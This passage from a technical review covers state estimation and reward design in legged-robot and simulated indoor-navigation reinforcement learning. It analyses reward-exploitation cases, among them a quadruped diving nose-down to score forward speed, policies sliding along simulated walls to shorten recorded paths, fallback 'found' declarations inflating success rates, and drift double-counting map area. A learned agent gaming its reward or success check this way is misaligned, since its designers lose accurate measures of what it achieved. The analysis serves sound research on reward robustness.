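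In *Attention-Based Neural-Augmented Kalman Filter for Legged Robot State Estimation*, Lee and Kim (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between a standard filter's error and slip, which they graded by how fast the supposedly planted feet were moving. Slip accounted for a little under half of the variation in the error. They then trained a neural network to correct the filter's estimate based on recent slip. Over 5 m of gravel, the corrected position was off by about 5 cm on average, compared with 70 cm for a filter that simply gives slipping feet less weight. But on a 100 m outdoor walk over soft grass, the corrected estimate fell slightly short of the true distance, which Lee and Kim attribute to feet that kept sinking and slipping.

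### A reward for falling forward

Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained a commercial four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, to walk without any practice in simulation. The policy chose target angles for the robot's 12 joints 20 times a second. At each step the reward was

reward = r(v) − 0.1 × (turning rate)²

Here v is the forward speed, and r(v) compares it with a target speed:

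- Between the target and twice the target, r is 1.
- Below the target, r is 1 − (target − v) / (2 × target). It reaches zero when the robot walks backward at the target speed.
- Above twice the target, r declines, and it is zero from four times the target upward.

A robot that stands still earns 0.5. The reward formula contains no destination, and the turning penalty hardly discourages circling. A robot that walks one lap per minute turns at about 0.1 radians per second, which lowers its reward by 0.001 per step out of a possible 1.

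In early experiments with the real robot, v was the speed along the robot's forward axis, which runs from its tail to its nose. The robot responded by diving onto its head. When the body tips nose-down, the forward axis points partly at the floor, so falling counts as moving forward. A body pitched down by 60 degrees and dropping vertically at 1 m/s has a speed along the forward axis of 1 × sin 60°, or 0.87 m/s, although it is not moving across the floor.

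A perfect sensor would also have measured 0.87 m/s during the dive, because the robot really was moving that fast in the direction of its nose. As with the bicycle that rode in circles, the designers had rewarded the wrong quantity, so a better filter would not have stopped the diving.

Smith and colleagues stopped this by projecting the forward velocity onto the ground plane. If they project the robot's whole velocity, the vertical fall in the example earns no speed reward. If they project only the part along the robot's forward axis, as the paper's wording suggests, the 0.87 is multiplied by cos 60°, giving 0.43, and it falls to zero only when the nose points straight down. A robot that walks with its body level loses almost no speed reward in either case.

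The robot's dive is a little surprising, because standing still earns 10 points per second under the published formula. A half-second dive earns at most 5 points more than standing, and if it ends the run, the robot misses the 5 points it would have earned by standing for the next half second. A robot trained to maximize its reward over a few seconds should have learned to stand. The early experiments may have used a different formula or a different rule for ending a run (the published one is a tilt of more than 30 degrees), or the robot may not have fallen often enough to learn how much reward it loses by falling.

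### Learning from a speed that reads low

At first, the team measured the robot's speed indoors with a virtual-reality tracking system. This wasn't practical outdoors, so they switched to a Kalman filter that combined acceleration with leg motion. The filter was much less accurate than the tracking system and consistently underestimated the speed, so the robot earned far less reward in the real world than in simulation.

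The robot still learned to walk in all four runs on foam floor tiles, using fewer than 20,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of data and 20 minutes in total. At the start it mostly shuffled backward. After 5 minutes it was inching forward, after 10 it was taking large steps but losing its balance, and after 15 it had settled on a more cautious gait that kept it upright. It also learned in about 20 minutes on a memory-foam mattress, a lawn, a hiking trail and a layer of bark mulch about 30 cm deep.

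Mulch is the most relevant of these surfaces to slip. The robot sank until the lower half of its legs was buried. Its legs could have churned through the loose bark and registered forward speed without moving the body, much as Opportunity's wheels did in the sand. Instead, the robot learned to kick up its front feet and pull itself through. The reward stops rising at the target speed, so slipping in place could have earned as much as walking, but no more. The reward formula alone therefore does not explain why the robot walked.

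People had to pick the robot up and turn it round at the edge of the training area, and the program gave zero reward whenever no foot was touching the ground. This rule may have limited a different error in the speed estimate, because it removed the reward for leaping with all four feet in the air, when the filter had no planted foot to correct the estimate.

*Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (Smith, Kew and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that this kind of filter was good enough for training outdoors. The robot learned in simulation to imitate recorded or animated movements, then continued training on a slippery lawn and three indoor surfaces. The filter treated a foot as stationary whenever its contact sensor was triggered. When compared with motion capture, the speed estimate was reasonable. The position estimate drifted over several episodes but stayed accurate enough within each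 one to compute the reward.

That reward depended much less on odometry, so inflating the estimated speed would have increased it very little. Three quarters of the reward's weight went to matching the joint angles, joint speeds and foot positions of the example movement, which the robot could measure without knowing where it was. The other quarter concerned the motion of the body, including its tilt and heading, which the sensors measured well.

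The robot also used its drifting position estimate after each episode, when it walked forward or backward, whichever would bring it closer to its starting point. If the estimate of that point has drifted by 2 m, the robot will keep returning to a place 2 m from the actual starting point. The robot occasionally left the training area, and a person carried it back. An estimate can therefore be accurate enough for learning to walk but too inaccurate for reaching a particular place.

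### All four feet on the ground

Bohlinger and colleagues relied more heavily on estimated speed, calling it the main reward signal. Their robot, a 12 kg quadruped called HoneyBadger, has no contact sensors in its feet, so its leg odometry treats all four feet as always on the ground. In a trot at 0.5 m/s, the two planted feet move backward relative to the body at 0.5 m/s while the other two swing forward about as fast, so averaging the body speeds inferred from all four feet would give about zero. The filter's estimate doesn't fall that far, presumably because it also uses the accelerometer, but it is consistently too low.

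The robot learned to walk forward from 20,000 steps at 40 per second, or just over 8 minutes of training. Including falls, resets and turning the robot round, the sessions took 17 to 30 minutes. The fastest gait reached 0.85 m/s on an office floor. The reward used the same speed formula as *A Walk in the Park*, with added penalties for tilting and high joint torques. In simulation, these penalties halved the number of falls.

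In *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills*, Hafner, Hertweck and colleagues used an even rougher estimate. They assumed the robot's lowest foot was touching the ground and not slipping, and calculated the body's speed from that foot's motion, without a contact sensor. The reward had no target speed, so faster was always better. They accepted that the assumption would sometimes be wrong but argued that useful gaits would emerge anyway. A real four-legged robot learned to walk at about 0.3 m/s after roughly 40 minutes of practice.

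All but one of the simulated robots reached 0.59 to 1.45 m/s. The exception, a three-legged robot, ended at 0.01 m/s, even though the results list it as having learned to walk forward after 240 episodes. The designers had expected this body to depend on friction, since three legs leave it few other ways to move. These numbers could come from a robot that collected reward by sliding its feet or from one that never found a workable gait. The paper gives no cause, so the case can't count as an exploit.

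### Why a low reading can be harmless

Suppose an estimator always shows 70 percent of the true speed. If the reward is only the estimated speed, a faster gait still gets a higher reward than a slower one, so the ranking of gaits doesn't change. A constant underestimate of, say, 0.1 m/s doesn't change it either.

Bohlinger and colleagues also defined a reward for walking as fast as possible, with penalties for turning, tilting and torque. If the estimated speed is 30 percent low, each penalty weighs about 1.4 times as much relative to speed as the designer intended. The robot may then learn a slower, gentler gait than it would have with an exact reading.

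With a target speed, however, a robot whose speed estimate is too low has to move faster than the target for the estimate to match it. If the estimate is 30 percent low, a robot told to move at exactly 0.5 m/s would move at 0.71 m/s. If it also measured distance by adding up its estimated speed over time, and stopped at an estimated 10 m, it would have travelled 14.3 m.

The reward in *A Walk in the Park* tolerates this kind of error well because it is constant over a range of speeds. The table shows r(v) for a target of 0.5 m/s.

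| Actual speed | Exact reading | Reading 30 percent low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 m/s | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 m/s | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 m/s | 0.8 | 1 |

Any speed between 0.71 and 1.0 m/s earns full reward with either reading. A robot that is too slow earns less than it should, which fits the gap between simulated and real rewards, but speeding up still raises its reward.

All of this assumes that the error is the same for every gait. Suppose one gait moves at 0.6 m/s and the filter shows 60 percent of that, while another moves at 0.5 m/s and the filter shows 80 percent. The estimated speeds are 0.36 and 0.40 m/s, so the slower gait earns more. This can happen when the filter treats all feet as planted, because the size of the error can then depend on how the lifted feet move. A robot could raise its reward by changing how it swings its feet, without walking any faster.

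There is some evidence that the error depends on the gait. Bohlinger and colleagues found that without a filter to smooth the policy's commands, early policies moved the joints in a jittery way, which made the speed estimate inaccurate and hurt learning. The robot's actions therefore affected the error in the estimate it was learning from. But the paper describes this as an obstacle to learning, and doesn't report that the robot came to jitter more because jittering increased its reward.

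The weakness of the speed estimate was clearer when the team trained the robot on a harder task, walking in any direction at randomly chosen target speeds of up to 0.5 m/s forward, backward and sideways. In simulation, one version of the controller could learn this only through a curriculum, in which the program adds new directions once the robot reaches 95 percent of its target speed in the old ones. On the real robot, the speed estimate was too noisy and drifted too much to show when the robot had reached that threshold, so the team left the curriculum out. Without it, this version ended up standing still. Another version, which started from a built-in stepping rhythm, reached 0.25 m/s forward and 0.15 m/s sideways.

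Because the speed estimate read low, the robot should have overshot its target speeds, but the reported speeds fell short of them. The robot was probably limited by what it had learned rather than by the bias. If the reported speeds came from the same filter, however, the true speeds were somewhat higher.

### Steering a robot with a false speed

A biased speed estimate can also misdirect a robot trained with exact rewards. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained policies for a Laikago, another four-legged robot, entirely in simulation. The simulator supplied the body's exact motion for both the reward and the policy's observations. On the real robot, a Kalman filter estimated the body's speed, and accelerometer errors biased the estimate. When the operators told the robot to step in place, it drifted across the floor.

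They corrected this by adding an artificial offset to the estimated speed. They then found that they could steer the robot with the same offset. If they added a positive amount to the sideways speed reading, the robot moved in the negative direction at a matching speed. The policy had learned to keep its sideways speed at zero, and all it could act on was the reading:

reading = actual speed + offset = 0, so actual speed = −offset

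With an offset of 0.1 m/s, the robot would move 6 m sideways in a minute while its reading stayed at zero. The policy had never been explicitly trained to walk sideways.

Only the observations were wrong here, so removing the offset would stop the sideways walk without retraining. The robots in *A Walk in the Park* and *Gait in Eight* used estimated speed as both a reward and an observation, so a biased estimate could affect what they learned and how they moved afterwards.

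### Estimators that look for slip

Newer estimators try to recognise slip and reduce its effect. Girgin and Kilic give each foot two scores between 0 and 1. One rises with the force on the foot. The other falls as the foot's estimated speed over the ground increases:

speed score = 1 − (foot speed / 0.45 m/s)² / 2, or zero if this is negative

The filter multiplies each foot's force and speed scores. The lower the product, the less that foot changes the speed estimate. A foot in the air scores near zero for force. A loaded foot that slides at 0.64 m/s or more scores zero for speed, so it has almost no effect on the estimate.

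The test mostly accepts slower slip. A firmly loaded foot sliding at 0.3 m/s has a speed score of 1 − 0.44/2, or 0.78. This setting is reasonable for ordinary walking, because the estimated foot speed is noisy and a strict test would reject many good footholds. But several of these robots learned to walk at only about 0.3 m/s.

A steady slide is harder still to detect, because the foot's speed over the ground is computed from the filter's estimate of the body's speed. If a robot on a slippery floor keeps stepping on the spot, with each planted foot sliding backward at 0.3 m/s, the filter at first estimates that the body is at rest and the feet are sliding. As the planted feet pull the estimated body speed up toward 0.3 m/s, their own estimated speed falls toward zero and their scores rise toward 1. Eventually the filter estimates that the robot is walking forward with perfect grip. The accelerometer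 can't correct this, because it gives the same reading at a constant speed as at rest. It could reveal the error only while the estimated speed was rising, when it would measure no matching acceleration.

Lee and Kim also compute slip from the estimated motion of the body, so their network's input has a similar weakness, although the network may have learned to detect some slides from other signs. On a sheet of Teflon, its position error was 26 cm over 5 m, about half that of the best competing method.

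*REAL* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimates a robot's speed without assuming that its planted feet don't slip, because that assumption often fails when the robot leaps over gaps and hurdles. A neural network estimates the speed, and the uncertainty of that estimate, from the last ten sets of sensor readings. When the uncertainty is high, as in a slip or a jump, a Kalman filter relies more on the accelerometer and gyroscope. This cut the typical speed error from 0.52 with a simpler network to 0.23, but it raised the success rate in simulated obstacle courses only from 73 to 78 percent.

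In *REAL*, the speed estimate affected only what the policy observed, because the simulator supplied the training rewards. *Safe Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation via Combined Model and Learning-based Control* (2026) also addresses observation error, adding noise to the policy's observations during training based on the Kalman filter's uncertainty, so that the policy learns to cope with an imperfect speed reading. Training this way would not correct a biased reward.

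None of the published tests of these estimators used a robot that was learning from a reward the estimator computed. Girgin and Kilic used recorded walks, and Lee and Kim used a controller that had finished training and got no reward for slipping. Low error in such tests shows that an estimator works for the gaits a robot already has. A robot rewarded for its estimated speed would also try many other gaits during training and keep those with the highest estimated speeds.

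## Simulated indoor navigation: from perfect position to estimated position

Most studies of simulated indoor navigation compute the reward from the robot's exact position, even when the robot has to navigate by an estimate of it. Unlike the walking robots, these robots therefore can't gain reward from an error in their own estimate. They still have to work out from imperfect measurements where they are and when to stop.

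### The PointGoal task and its reward

Researchers usually run these experiments in Habitat, a simulator in which a virtual robot moves through 3D scans of real buildings. In Habitat's PointGoal task, the robot starts at a random spot in an unfamiliar building, without a map, and receives the coordinates of a goal, such as 5 m north and 10 m east of the start. It can move forward 25 cm, turn left, turn right or stop. The stop command ends the run, which succeeds only if the robot is within a set distance of the goal, originally 20 cm, when it gives the command.

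Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, used a reward with three parts, which later teams kept with small changes:

- At each step, the robot earns a distance-to-goal reward, measured in metres along the shortest walkable path.
- Each step costs 0.01.
- A successful stop earns 2.5 × SPL. SPL, short for "success weighted by path length", is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the robot's path, or zero if the run fails.

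Suppose the goal is 10 m straight ahead. Ignoring discounting, a robot that makes forty forward moves and then stops earns 10 + 2.5 − 0.41 = 12.09. A robot that stops half a metre short earns 9.5 − 0.39 = 9.11, about three quarters as much, even though its run counts as a failure.

Computing the walkable distance requires the robot's exact position and a complete map of the building. Only the simulator has either one, so the reward is available only during training, as Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues point out in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022). A real robot exploring an unfamiliar house could not compute this reward even with a perfect position sensor, because it would still lack the map.

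### Taking the position sensor away

Wijmans and colleagues first gave the robot an ideal sensor for its position and heading and trained it for 2.5 billion steps, which they equate to 80 years of human experience. The best version reached the goal in 99.9 percent of runs in buildings it had not trained in. On trips of 20 to 25 m, a robot with both the position sensor and a camera had an SPL of 0.95, compared with about 0.3 for a robot with only the sensor. A robot with only a camera reached an SPL of just 0.15 after the same number of training steps.

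In Datta and colleagues' experiments, success fell from 94.8 percent to 9.9 percent when the robots had no position information. These robots still headed roughly the right way and stopped an average of 1.6 m from the goal. A robot with exact coordinates can stop when the remaining distance is nearly zero, but one without them has to judge that distance from what it has seen on the way.

The simplest substitute for the sensor is dead reckoning, which assumes that the robot carries out every command exactly. In a simulator without motor noise, this assumption fails only when the robot hits something. If a sofa blocks a forward move, the estimated position advances 25 cm even though the robot hasn't moved, the same error that wheel odometry makes when wheels spin in place. Collisions alone limited dead reckoning to 31 percent success.

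Real motors are also inexact. Datta and colleagues added random errors to the simulated motion, based on measurements of LoCoBot, a low-cost wheeled robot. Dead reckoning then succeeded in 2.3 percent of runs. In 2020 the annual Habitat competition adopted a harder version that also had noise in the camera images. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation*, Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) report that policies with a 99.6 percent success rate under ideal conditions succeeded 0.3 percent of the time in this version.

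### Learned visual odometry

All three teams that recovered some of this loss used the same basic design. A neural network compares two successive camera images and estimates how far the robot has moved and turned. The software uses each estimate to update the goal's coordinates relative to the robot, and a separate policy chooses the next action from those coordinates and the current image. The simulator supplies the exact movement between each pair of training images, so the network can learn from its errors. Nothing corrects its estimates during navigation, so the errors add up as they do in wheel odometry.

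Learning the policy and the odometry separately saves a lot of training. A policy takes billions of steps to train, while the odometry network can learn from a fixed collection of image pairs. Zhao and colleagues trained the policy with exact positions, then replaced these with the odometry network's estimates. If the robot or the floor changes, only the odometry network needs retraining.

The table gives success rates in a standard set of 14 buildings that the robots had not seen in training.

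| Work | Noise | Exact position | Learned visual odometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | None | 94.8% | 53.5% |
| Datta and colleagues | Motion | 92.4% | 6.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Motion and camera | 97% | 82% |
| Partsey and colleagues | Motion and camera | 99.8% | 96.0% |

The last two rows use a success radius of 36 cm instead of 20 cm, so part of the improvement comes from an easier test. In the 2020 competition, which scored everyone by the same rules, the system from Datta and colleagues succeeded in 15.7 percent of runs and the one from Zhao and colleagues in 71.7 percent. Partsey and colleagues reached 94 percent in the 2021 competition.

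Noise has little effect in the exact-position column, so the robots could cope with inaccurate motors and grainy images when they knew their exact position. Partsey and colleagues conclude that position estimation was the only remaining bottleneck in this test.

Much of the improvement came from giving the network the command the robot had just carried out. A blocked forward move and a turn on the spot produce different errors, and Zhao and colleagues trained a separate network for each command, which raised success from 68 to 75 percent. Partsey and colleagues gained most from increasing the training data from half a million image pairs to 5 million. They also mirrored images left to right, so the network trained on a reversed version of every house as well.

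Datta and colleagues also retrained the policy with the estimated positions while still computing rewards from exact ones. In this setup, a policy can earn more reward by avoiding actions that cause odometry errors, such as brushing against furniture. Retraining improved the score for partial progress from 0.49 to 0.58, but the success rate rose only from 5.8 to 6.0 percent.

Partsey and colleagues found the same gap between progress and arrival when they tested a real LoCoBot without further training. Over nine runs, the robot covered an average of 92 percent of the distance to the goal but succeeded only once. On a 5 m trip, the remaining 8 percent would be 40 cm, just outside a 36 cm success radius. The odometry also transferred poorly to a different collection of scanned buildings, where success was 94.4 percent with exact positions and 79.4 percent with the odometry network, so the network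 had partly learned the look of the buildings it was trained in.

### Sliding along walls

Some exploits remained possible even when the reward was based on exact positions. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine navigation policies on a real LoCoBot in a room with cardboard boxes, and in a simulated copy made by scanning the room. Each policy drove five routes three times in each of three box arrangements. The runs on the real robot took 40.5 hours in total.

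Under the 2019 Habitat competition settings, almost every policy succeeded in nearly all of its simulated runs, but success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18, where 0 means the simulated rates are no help in predicting the real ones and 1 means they predict them perfectly.

The main cause they identified was the simulator's treatment of collisions. When the virtual robot hit an obstacle, it slid along the surface. The policies had learned to steer into obstacles and slide around them, but a real LoCoBot stops when its bumper touches something.

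Habitat also measured the path in a way that favoured sliding. It recorded each step as the straight line between the robot's positions before and after the step. If a robot slides 10 cm along one side of a box and 10 cm along the next in a single step, it travels 20 cm, but Habitat records the 14 cm line through the corner of the box. The recorded path could therefore be shorter than the shortest path a robot could drive, and a shorter path raises the SPL part of the reward. Although both positions were exact, the recorded path length had an error that depended on the robot's actions, and training increased that error. Kadian and colleagues do not report how much of the benefit came from the shorter recorded paths and how much from saving the steps needed to avoid obstacles.

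After the simulator was changed so that the robot stopped on contact, the correlation for success rose from 0.18 to 0.844, and the correlation for SPL from 0.603 to 0.875. The number of policy pairs, out of 36, that ranked in the opposite order on the real robot fell from 9 to 5.

They searched 22 combinations of sliding and motor noise for the best correlation and judged them all on the same nine policies, so the winning figures are probably somewhat inflated. But the best combination differed from the original competition only in disabling sliding, since neither had motor noise. Selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

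The evidence that training with sliding made policies worse on the real robot is weaker. In simulated homes, one policy trained with sliding fell from an SPL of 0.66 to 0.35 when sliding was switched off, while a similar policy trained without it fell only from 0.68 to 0.59. Kadian and colleagues write that policies that rely on sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". Yet in their room, the three policies trained with sliding had an average SPL of 0.61 on the real robot, and the six trained without it averaged 0.55. The two groups also trained with different amounts of motor noise, and a single room with boxes may have offered few chances to exploit sliding. Sliding most clearly harmed the comparison between policies, because it gave good and bad ones almost the same score.

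The 2020 competition soon adopted this fix and disabled sliding. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) also disabled it so that the robot "cannot cheat in simulation".

In tests on a real robot, the success check also had to rely on an estimated position. Kadian and colleagues compared two ways of estimating it against tape measurements in 45 tests. Wheel odometry combined with inertial sensors was off by about 40 cm on average, since the robot's constant stopping and starting added to the drift. A laser scanner that matched its readings to the surroundings was off by about 7 cm. The success radius was 20 cm, so a check based on wheel odometry would often have been wrong. They therefore used the laser both to guide the robot and to judge whether it had arrived.

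### Indoor navigation in 2025 and 2026

PointGoal navigation with an exact position has become a standard component of larger systems. *ImagineNav++* (2025) uses a vision-language model (a program trained on both images and text) to choose where to go next, then passes the coordinates to an existing PointGoal policy. Newer tests also often supply the position. *IndustryNav* (2025), which tests vision-language models in simulated industrial sites, gives the model its current position, the target's position and the remaining distance at every step.

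Li, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Navigation Transformer with Pose Attention*, report 93.3 percent success within 20 cm of the goal. Their robot receives its exact position and plans from depth images taken on an earlier tour of the building, without using its current view. They suggest that a real robot could track its position with a laser scanner and inertial sensors. The robot in *CPNav* (2026), which searches for named objects, already gets its position this way, with wheel odometry as a third input.

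Results are lower when the robot has only its camera. In *LoGoPlanner*, Peng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to estimate the robot's movement, reconstruct nearby obstacles and plan a path. On simulated trips of 4 to 10 m, it succeeded in 57.3 percent of runs in cluttered homes and 67.1 percent in commercial buildings. In real-world tests, it succeeded in 17 of 20 runs with a wheeled robot in an office, 14 of 20 with a four-legged robot in a home, and 10 of 20 with a humanoid in an industrial setting.

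Position errors probably don't explain the whole gap between 93 and 57 percent. The buildings and the tasks also differ, and Peng and colleagues have evidence that obstacles were the bigger problem. When they tested two other planners with visual odometry and again with exact positions, exact positions raised success by only 1 to 2.4 percentage points. Training their own network to estimate its movement added 1.8 points in homes, while training it to reconstruct obstacles later added 4.9. Position therefore seems to be the only bottleneck in the Habitat competition, but not in every indoor test. Good visual odometry drifts little over a few metres, and a robot in a cluttered room can fail in many other ways.

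In the same test, the 2019 policy from Wijmans and colleagues had a success rate of only 0.4 percent in homes and 5.3 percent in commercial buildings. Peng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and to sparse, noisy rewards. The missing position sensor is at least as likely a cause, since the success rate of similar policies had already dropped to 0.3 percent when the 2020 competition removed that sensor.

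### Reaching a target with a drifting position

A PointGoal target is only a pair of coordinates, and the robot may find nothing there to recognise. If the target is an object, the robot can use its camera for the last few metres. *Macro-Action Topological Navigation under Noisy Localization using Reinforcement Learning* (Hakenes and Glasmachers, 2026) tested how much position error a robot can tolerate with object targets.

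The simulated robot has to find one, two or three objects in a fixed order in an unfamiliar Habitat apartment. As it explores, it builds a map of the objects it has seen and the spots it has visited, with links between nearby spots. A learned network chooses which of the known objects to visit next. A hand-written controller then drives the robot there along the links.

The robot first estimates its position by assuming that each command worked as intended, although the simulator adds random errors of about 1 degree per turn and 1 cm per forward move. When it sees a known object again, it matches distinctive points on the object with their recorded positions to calculate its own position. A Kalman filter combines the two estimates. The software never corrects an object's position once it is recorded, so the map as a whole gradually becomes distorted. In the tests with one target, the median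 position error was 1.46 m.

Such an error does little harm if the robot and the nearby objects share it. Suppose the robot's estimated position is 1.5 m too far east when it first sees a sofa 2 m to its north. The software also records the sofa 1.5 m too far east, so the map correctly places it 2 m north of the robot. If the robot returns with an estimate that is 1.7 m too far east, the sofa's mapped position relative to the robot is off by only 20 cm. The harm depends on how much the error has changed since the robot recorded the object. Matching the sofa's recorded points also pulls the estimate back toward the old error of 1.5 m, which makes the map locally consistent again but not correct.

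Once the target is in view, the controller stops relying on the position estimate. It turns the robot until the target is centred in the image, drives it forward, and declares the target found when the depth camera shows that it is close. The target serves the same purpose as the beacon in the sand example.

In the PointGoal task, the robot receives its goal relative to the starting point, so all the drift since the start counts. An error of 1.46 m would put the robot far outside a radius of 20 or even 36 cm around the goal. The same estimate can still be good enough for finding a sofa.

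The results support visual homing more strongly than they support the position filter. Hakenes and Glasmachers also tested a version without the filter, whose typical heading error was about 80 degrees. They write that navigation "breaks down" in this version, but with one target it actually reached the object in 84.0 percent of runs, against 85.4 percent for the full system. With about 300 runs each, that difference could easily be due to chance. In two of the four harder task types, the version without the filter did better. They acknowledge that much of the reliability comes from the hand-written controller. The simulator also tells the robot which pixels belong to which object, so the robot never mistakes one object for another while homing.

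### Arrivals by chance

Hakenes and Glasmachers first counted successes in the conventional way, requiring the robot to be within a small radius of the target when it declared the target found. By this measure, a robot that chose objects at random succeeded in 83.5 percent of runs with one target, close to the full system's 92.7 percent.

They traced this to the controller's fallback rule. If the robot makes no progress for a while, the controller declares the object found anyway, so the robot can move on to something else. A wrong declaration carries no penalty and does not end the run. Some of these declarations happen to occur inside the success radius, and the conventional measure counts them as arrivals. The stricter "genuine" rate counts only runs in which the robot reached the target and stopped at it.

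| One target | Conventional success | Genuine success |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position | 100% | 96.9% |
| Full system | 92.7% | 85.4% |
| Random choice of objects | 83.5% | 54.1% |

The correction is small for the full system and large for the random one. The random system takes about four times as many steps in its successful runs, so it has more opportunities to give up inside the radius by chance. If each give-up had a 10 percent chance of landing inside the radius, ten of them would produce at least one "arrival" 65 percent of the time. A PointGoal robot gets only one chance, because its first stop command ends the run.

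Longer tasks make the problem worse. With three targets and a reward for each, the full system succeeded 57.3 percent of the time by the conventional measure and 27.0 percent by the genuine one, so more than half of its counted successes involved luck. Even with exact positions, the rate dropped from 100 to 79.8 percent.

The simulator measured the robot's distance from the target perfectly in all of these runs, so a more accurate sensor would not have helped. The conventional measure went wrong because it tested only where the robot was at the time of the declaration, but the designers wanted to know whether the robot could find the object.

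A robot within the radius has physically arrived, whatever the reason, and that may be enough for someone who needs it at the sofa and can see it there. But someone who relies on the robot's own signal also has to deal with all the wrong declarations, which the conventional rate leaves out. The conventional rate is also a poor guide to how the robot would do under stricter rules, because chance arrivals would become rarer with a smaller radius or a limit on the number of declarations.

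*Memory Over Maps* (2026) describes a way to prevent some false arrivals instead of discounting them afterwards. Its robot also uses a PointGoal policy to approach an object. Before the robot carries out a stop command, the software predicts where the object's surface should appear in the current view and compares this with the depth camera's readings. If the readings match less than 5 percent of the points that should be in view, the robot moves forward instead of stopping.

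## Rewards computed from the robot's own map and position estimate

When a robot can't get exact positions from a simulator, some designers compute the reward from the robot's own map and position estimate. Several teams have added rules to limit the damage from errors in that estimate.

### New area on a drifting map

Chen and colleagues rewarded a simulated robot for adding area to its map. A depth camera measures the distance to everything in view, up to 3 m away, and the software marks each 5 cm square of the map as floor or obstacle. The robot earns 0.0005 for every previously unknown square and loses 0.006 when it bumps into something. It therefore earns 0.2 for a square metre of new map, and a collision cancels the reward for 12 squares.

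The software places each view on the map using the robot's position, which it estimates by dead reckoning. In some tests, Chen and colleagues added random noise to this estimate at every step. At their 10 percent setting, the noise shifted the estimated position by up to 2.5 cm along each axis and the estimated heading by up to 0.9 degrees per step. These errors add up, so the heading is typically off by about 11 degrees at the end of a 500-step training run.

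Drift like this can make one wall count twice. Suppose the robot records a wall 4 m long, leaves the room, and returns with an estimated position that is 30 cm too close to the wall. The software now draws the wall 30 cm beyond the first one, in space that was still unknown. The map gains 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 m², although the robot has seen nothing new. If the error points the other way, the second wall falls on floor that is already on the map. The robot then earns nothing, but it also loses nothing, because known squares never become unknown again. Position noise that averages zero therefore still raises the reward on average. The same thing happened with the parked robot whose satellite readings added up to 89 m of travel.

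Chen and colleagues don't report a robot that learned to exploit this. They relied on the robot learning to cope with the misaligned map. They scored the trained robots on maps built from actual positions, so the 16 percent loss of coverage described earlier is a loss of area actually covered. The paper doesn't give the area that the noisy reward counted, which would have shown how much of the reward was false.

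A robot probably gains too little reward from recording the same walls again for the behaviour to be worth learning. If drift pushed all four walls of a 4 m square room outward by half a metre, the map would gain 5² − 4² = 9 m², while a robot that kept moving through the house covered about 100 m².

Blocked moves could be a bigger problem. As published, the formula for the noisy estimate adds a full step even if an obstacle stops the robot. This robot can step sideways, so it could push against a side wall while facing down a long room. Each blocked step would shift the camera's view 25 cm across the map and add as much as 0.7 m² of false area, worth more than 20 times the collision penalty. The actual program may have handled blocked moves differently, since the estimate matched the true position in the noise-free tests.

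### Checking the map against the building

Comparing the robot's map with the real layout can avoid rewarding misplaced walls. Ramakrishnan, Al-Halah and Grauman (2020), in *Occupancy Anticipation for Efficient Exploration and Navigation*, rewarded the increase in the number of map squares that match the building. A wall drawn 30 cm too far out adds no reward, and the robot loses reward if the error overwrites squares that were correct. Their software also predicts the layout of places the robot has not seen, such as the floor behind a table, and the robot is rewarded for correct predictions.

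With noisy odometry, a robot with a depth camera correctly mapped 50.3 m² in the larger buildings under the new reward, and 44.2 m² under the usual reward for area seen. With exact odometry, the new reward made little difference (53.1 against 54.1 m²). A robot with only a colour camera did slightly worse with the new reward in both conditions. The usual reward in this comparison appears to have counted the area the robot actually saw, so it did not reward double walls either. The improvement probably came from the robot learning to move in ways that kept its map aligned.

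In *Massive Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning for Active SLAM*, Arce Llobera, Placed and colleagues (2026) trained 750 simulated robots at once to explore. In SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), a robot builds a map while using it to estimate its own position. The robots earned reward for entering new floor squares. The team used the simulator's exact positions to decide which squares a robot had entered, because with its own estimate, a robot could be rewarded for squares it never visited.

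*PUL-SLAM* (2025) describes a reward that combines newly mapped area, the uncertainty of the robot's pose, and a penalty based on the area gained per metre travelled. If the area comes from the robot's own map, a wall recorded twice raises the area term and improves the ratio used in the penalty.

Exact rewards can cause a different problem, which is unstable training when the learner relies on an estimated state. *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (2025) studies the control of a simulated physical system, not a robot. The reward came from the system's true state, but the learner predicted future rewards from an estimate of that state. Training became unstable when the two states differed, and computing the reward from the estimate as well avoided this mismatch. Robots don't always have this difficulty. When Datta and colleagues retrained their navigation policy with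 exact rewards and estimated positions, its partial-progress score rose. Using the estimate for both rewards and predictions may make learning steadier, but it gives the learner no way to detect errors in the estimate.

### Distance to the target from a particle filter

Botteghi and colleagues trained a robot in the Gazebo simulator with a reward based on its estimated distance from a target. They located the robot with a particle filter to get a more accurate distance than raw odometry gives.

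A particle filter keeps many guesses of the robot's pose and updates them after each move:

1. It shifts every guess by the motion that the wheel odometry shows, with some random variation.
2. It compares the latest laser readings with those the robot should get at each guessed pose, given the map so far.
3. It drops guesses that fit badly and copies those that fit well.

If the wheels slip, the odometry might show 10 cm of movement when the robot has moved only 7 cm. Pose guesses that moved about 7 cm fit the laser readings best, so the robot keeps those guesses and earns little reward for the 3 cm of slip. This works only if at least one guess is close to the true pose. If the robot stops moving while its wheels keep spinning, every guess may be too far ahead.

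The surroundings must also look different from different places. In a long, smooth corridor, the laser readings barely change as the robot moves, so the filter has to rely on the odometry. The training arena was only 5.5 by 4 m and contained obstacles, and the scanner could detect objects up to 2 m away, so the robot nearly always had something to compare with its map.

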